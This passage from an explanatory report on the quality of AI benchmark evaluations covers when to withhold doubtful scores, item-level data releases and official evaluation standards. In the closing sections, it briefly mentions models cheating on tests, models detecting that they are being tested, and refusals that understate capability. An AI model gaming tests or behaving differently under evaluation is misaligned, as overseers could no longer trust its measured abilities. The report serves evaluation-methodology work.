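An alarm from the check above is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely on a faulty result as on a sound one, so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 18. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If one result in 100 is faulty, a first alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 15%. A second, equally good check then raises it to 77% if it also gives an alarm, or lowers it to 1.9% if it gives a pass. If the two checks share a weakness, as two reviews by the same language model would, the second check should change the probability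 less.

When to stop depends on the cost of each kind of error. Using a score costs M if the score is faulty, and withholding it costs F if the score is sound. If p is the probability of a fault, withholding is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

For a routine product comparison, the two errors might do about the same harm, which puts the threshold at 50%. One alarm puts the probability of a fault at 15%, which would justify a second check but not withdrawing the score. If a developer is relying on a low score to release a model without extra safeguards against hacking, a missed fault might do 20 times as much harm as a delay, and the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. The developer should then hold the score back after the first alarm, and could use it if the second check is clean.

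A test that makes a model look more dangerous than it is leads to unnecessary safeguards. The evaluator may reasonably act on less evidence when they suspect the test underestimated a dangerous ability than when they suspect it overestimated one.

Sequential checking works only if the evaluator counts every result. Each check misses 10% of faults, so an evaluator who keeps checking a faulty score until it passes will get a clean result within five tries about 41% of the time.

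### What to do with a doubtful score

If the fault is in particular items or in the grader, the evaluator can correct the test and give it a new version number, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. The correction is credible if the evaluator applies it to every model and publishes the old and new scores together, but less so if the evaluator looks for faults only after disappointing results. Even when the test has no fault, a developer who runs it twice and keeps the better score gains about 0.8 points on average if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points.

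When the evaluator can't repair the test in time, a range of scores may still be useful. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 items, and 40 items are suspect, including 25 of its passes. Its score would be 325 / 500, or 65%, if it deserved to fail all 40, and 365 / 500, or 73%, if it deserved to pass them all. The ordinary margin for noise should be added to that range. NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, proposes a more precise way to calculate that margin in many cases and illustrates it with 22 models on three tests. But a confidence interval covers only the sources of error in its formula, which normally don't include a wrong answer key.

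Withholding the score makes sense when the range is too wide to support any decision, as with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluator should still disclose that the test took place and explain what went wrong. Otherwise a developer could withhold every unwelcome result and blame a fault.

If a safety decision can't wait for a new test, the evaluator has to rely on other evidence, much as the A330 falls back on a simpler control law when it loses its airspeed readings. That evidence should not share the suspected fault, as it might if it came from the same harness. It also helps to choose the replacement evidence beforehand, because people who choose it afterwards can pick whatever supports the decision they prefer.

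The last option is to retire the test. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, critics noticed the timing. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a rival model, Grok 4.5, had just overtaken OpenAI on the test, and quotes the taunt that sore losers change the exam. The suspicion does not undermine the audit, in which engineers confirmed hundreds of broken tasks. But OpenAI could have avoided much of the suspicion by announcing in advance what would lead it to drop a test, such as an audited error rate above 10%.

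A replacement benchmark needs an audit before anyone recommends it, as SWE-Bench Pro's history shows. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail. The trail would contain the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset if there is one. The second score would be especially useful because readers could see whether the faults change the ranking.

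### Releasing the results of every item

Most of these checks need more than a total score. In the invented example, the 12-point gain means a net 60 more items passed. If outsiders could see which items were newly passed, they could check whether most of them had solutions online.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Evaluators already produce this information in every run but usually discard it after calculating the average. To show that sharing it is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

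One of their examples is a fault that no average could have revealed. A task in the bAbI test is meant to measure simple deduction. In a typical item, the model is told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must answer what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 items by which models passed them, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals each model tended to name, not only on its ability to reason.

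The strongest objection to publishing test items is that they can leak into training data. The researchers reply that developers can filter items out more easily if they know what the items are, but this only helps if developers are careful and honest. The researchers also accept safeguards such as keeping some items private, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing after a delay.

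Evaluators could also publish only a table showing which numbered items each model passed or failed. The table would reveal none of the questions but would be enough to compute the correlation statistics used to find bad items. It would not show when several models gave the same rejected answer, as they did on the FrontierMath sample problem.

The work is a smaller obstacle for a single evaluator, who only has to convert and check existing responses. Maintaining a shared archive is harder, and the researchers acknowledge that it would take sustained effort by many groups.

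Confidentiality is the most difficult problem for safety tests. Transcripts may contain a developer's trade secrets, and a successful attempt at a hacking task may be dangerous to publish. NIST suggests releasing a representative subset or, if even that is impossible, describing the settings and how the evaluators reviewed the transcripts. Published transcripts have helped NIST's own staff, who had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators ran it offline.

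PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started a programme that tests models on secret data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. As with FrontierMath, the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys for errors.

### Standards and official guidance

In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and Smith wrote that no standards existed for the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI, although EU law already required such evaluations for some models. They proposed four requirements, and three of them (internal validity, external validity and reproducibility) are now in the EU code.

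The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a requirement for internal validity, which is the closest to the subject here. Results must be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. The code suggests ways to demonstrate this, including using large enough samples, respecting canary strings, repeating runs under different conditions and inspecting transcripts in detail. Signatories must show that their evaluations are sound, but they have some choice in how, because these methods are only examples. The code also requires enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

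A saturated test can also be a legal problem. Under another provision of the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a model for a given risk if, among other conditions, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an older model already judged safe. Two models of very different ability can both score 97% on a saturated test. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but a margin of a few points would not help when the benchmark cannot distinguish the two models.

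Governments have also published voluntary advice. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends numbering each version of a test, comparing automatic graders with human judgement, scanning transcripts for cheating and investigating large differences from published scores. It also recommends reporting any signs that a model detected it was being tested. It leaves out how to interpret results and does not cover agent tests in depth. It describes as an open question what a small evaluator with limited money should check first.

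In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 with voluntary practices for running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a second draft on 24 November, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" means "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is how much a model improves what people can do.
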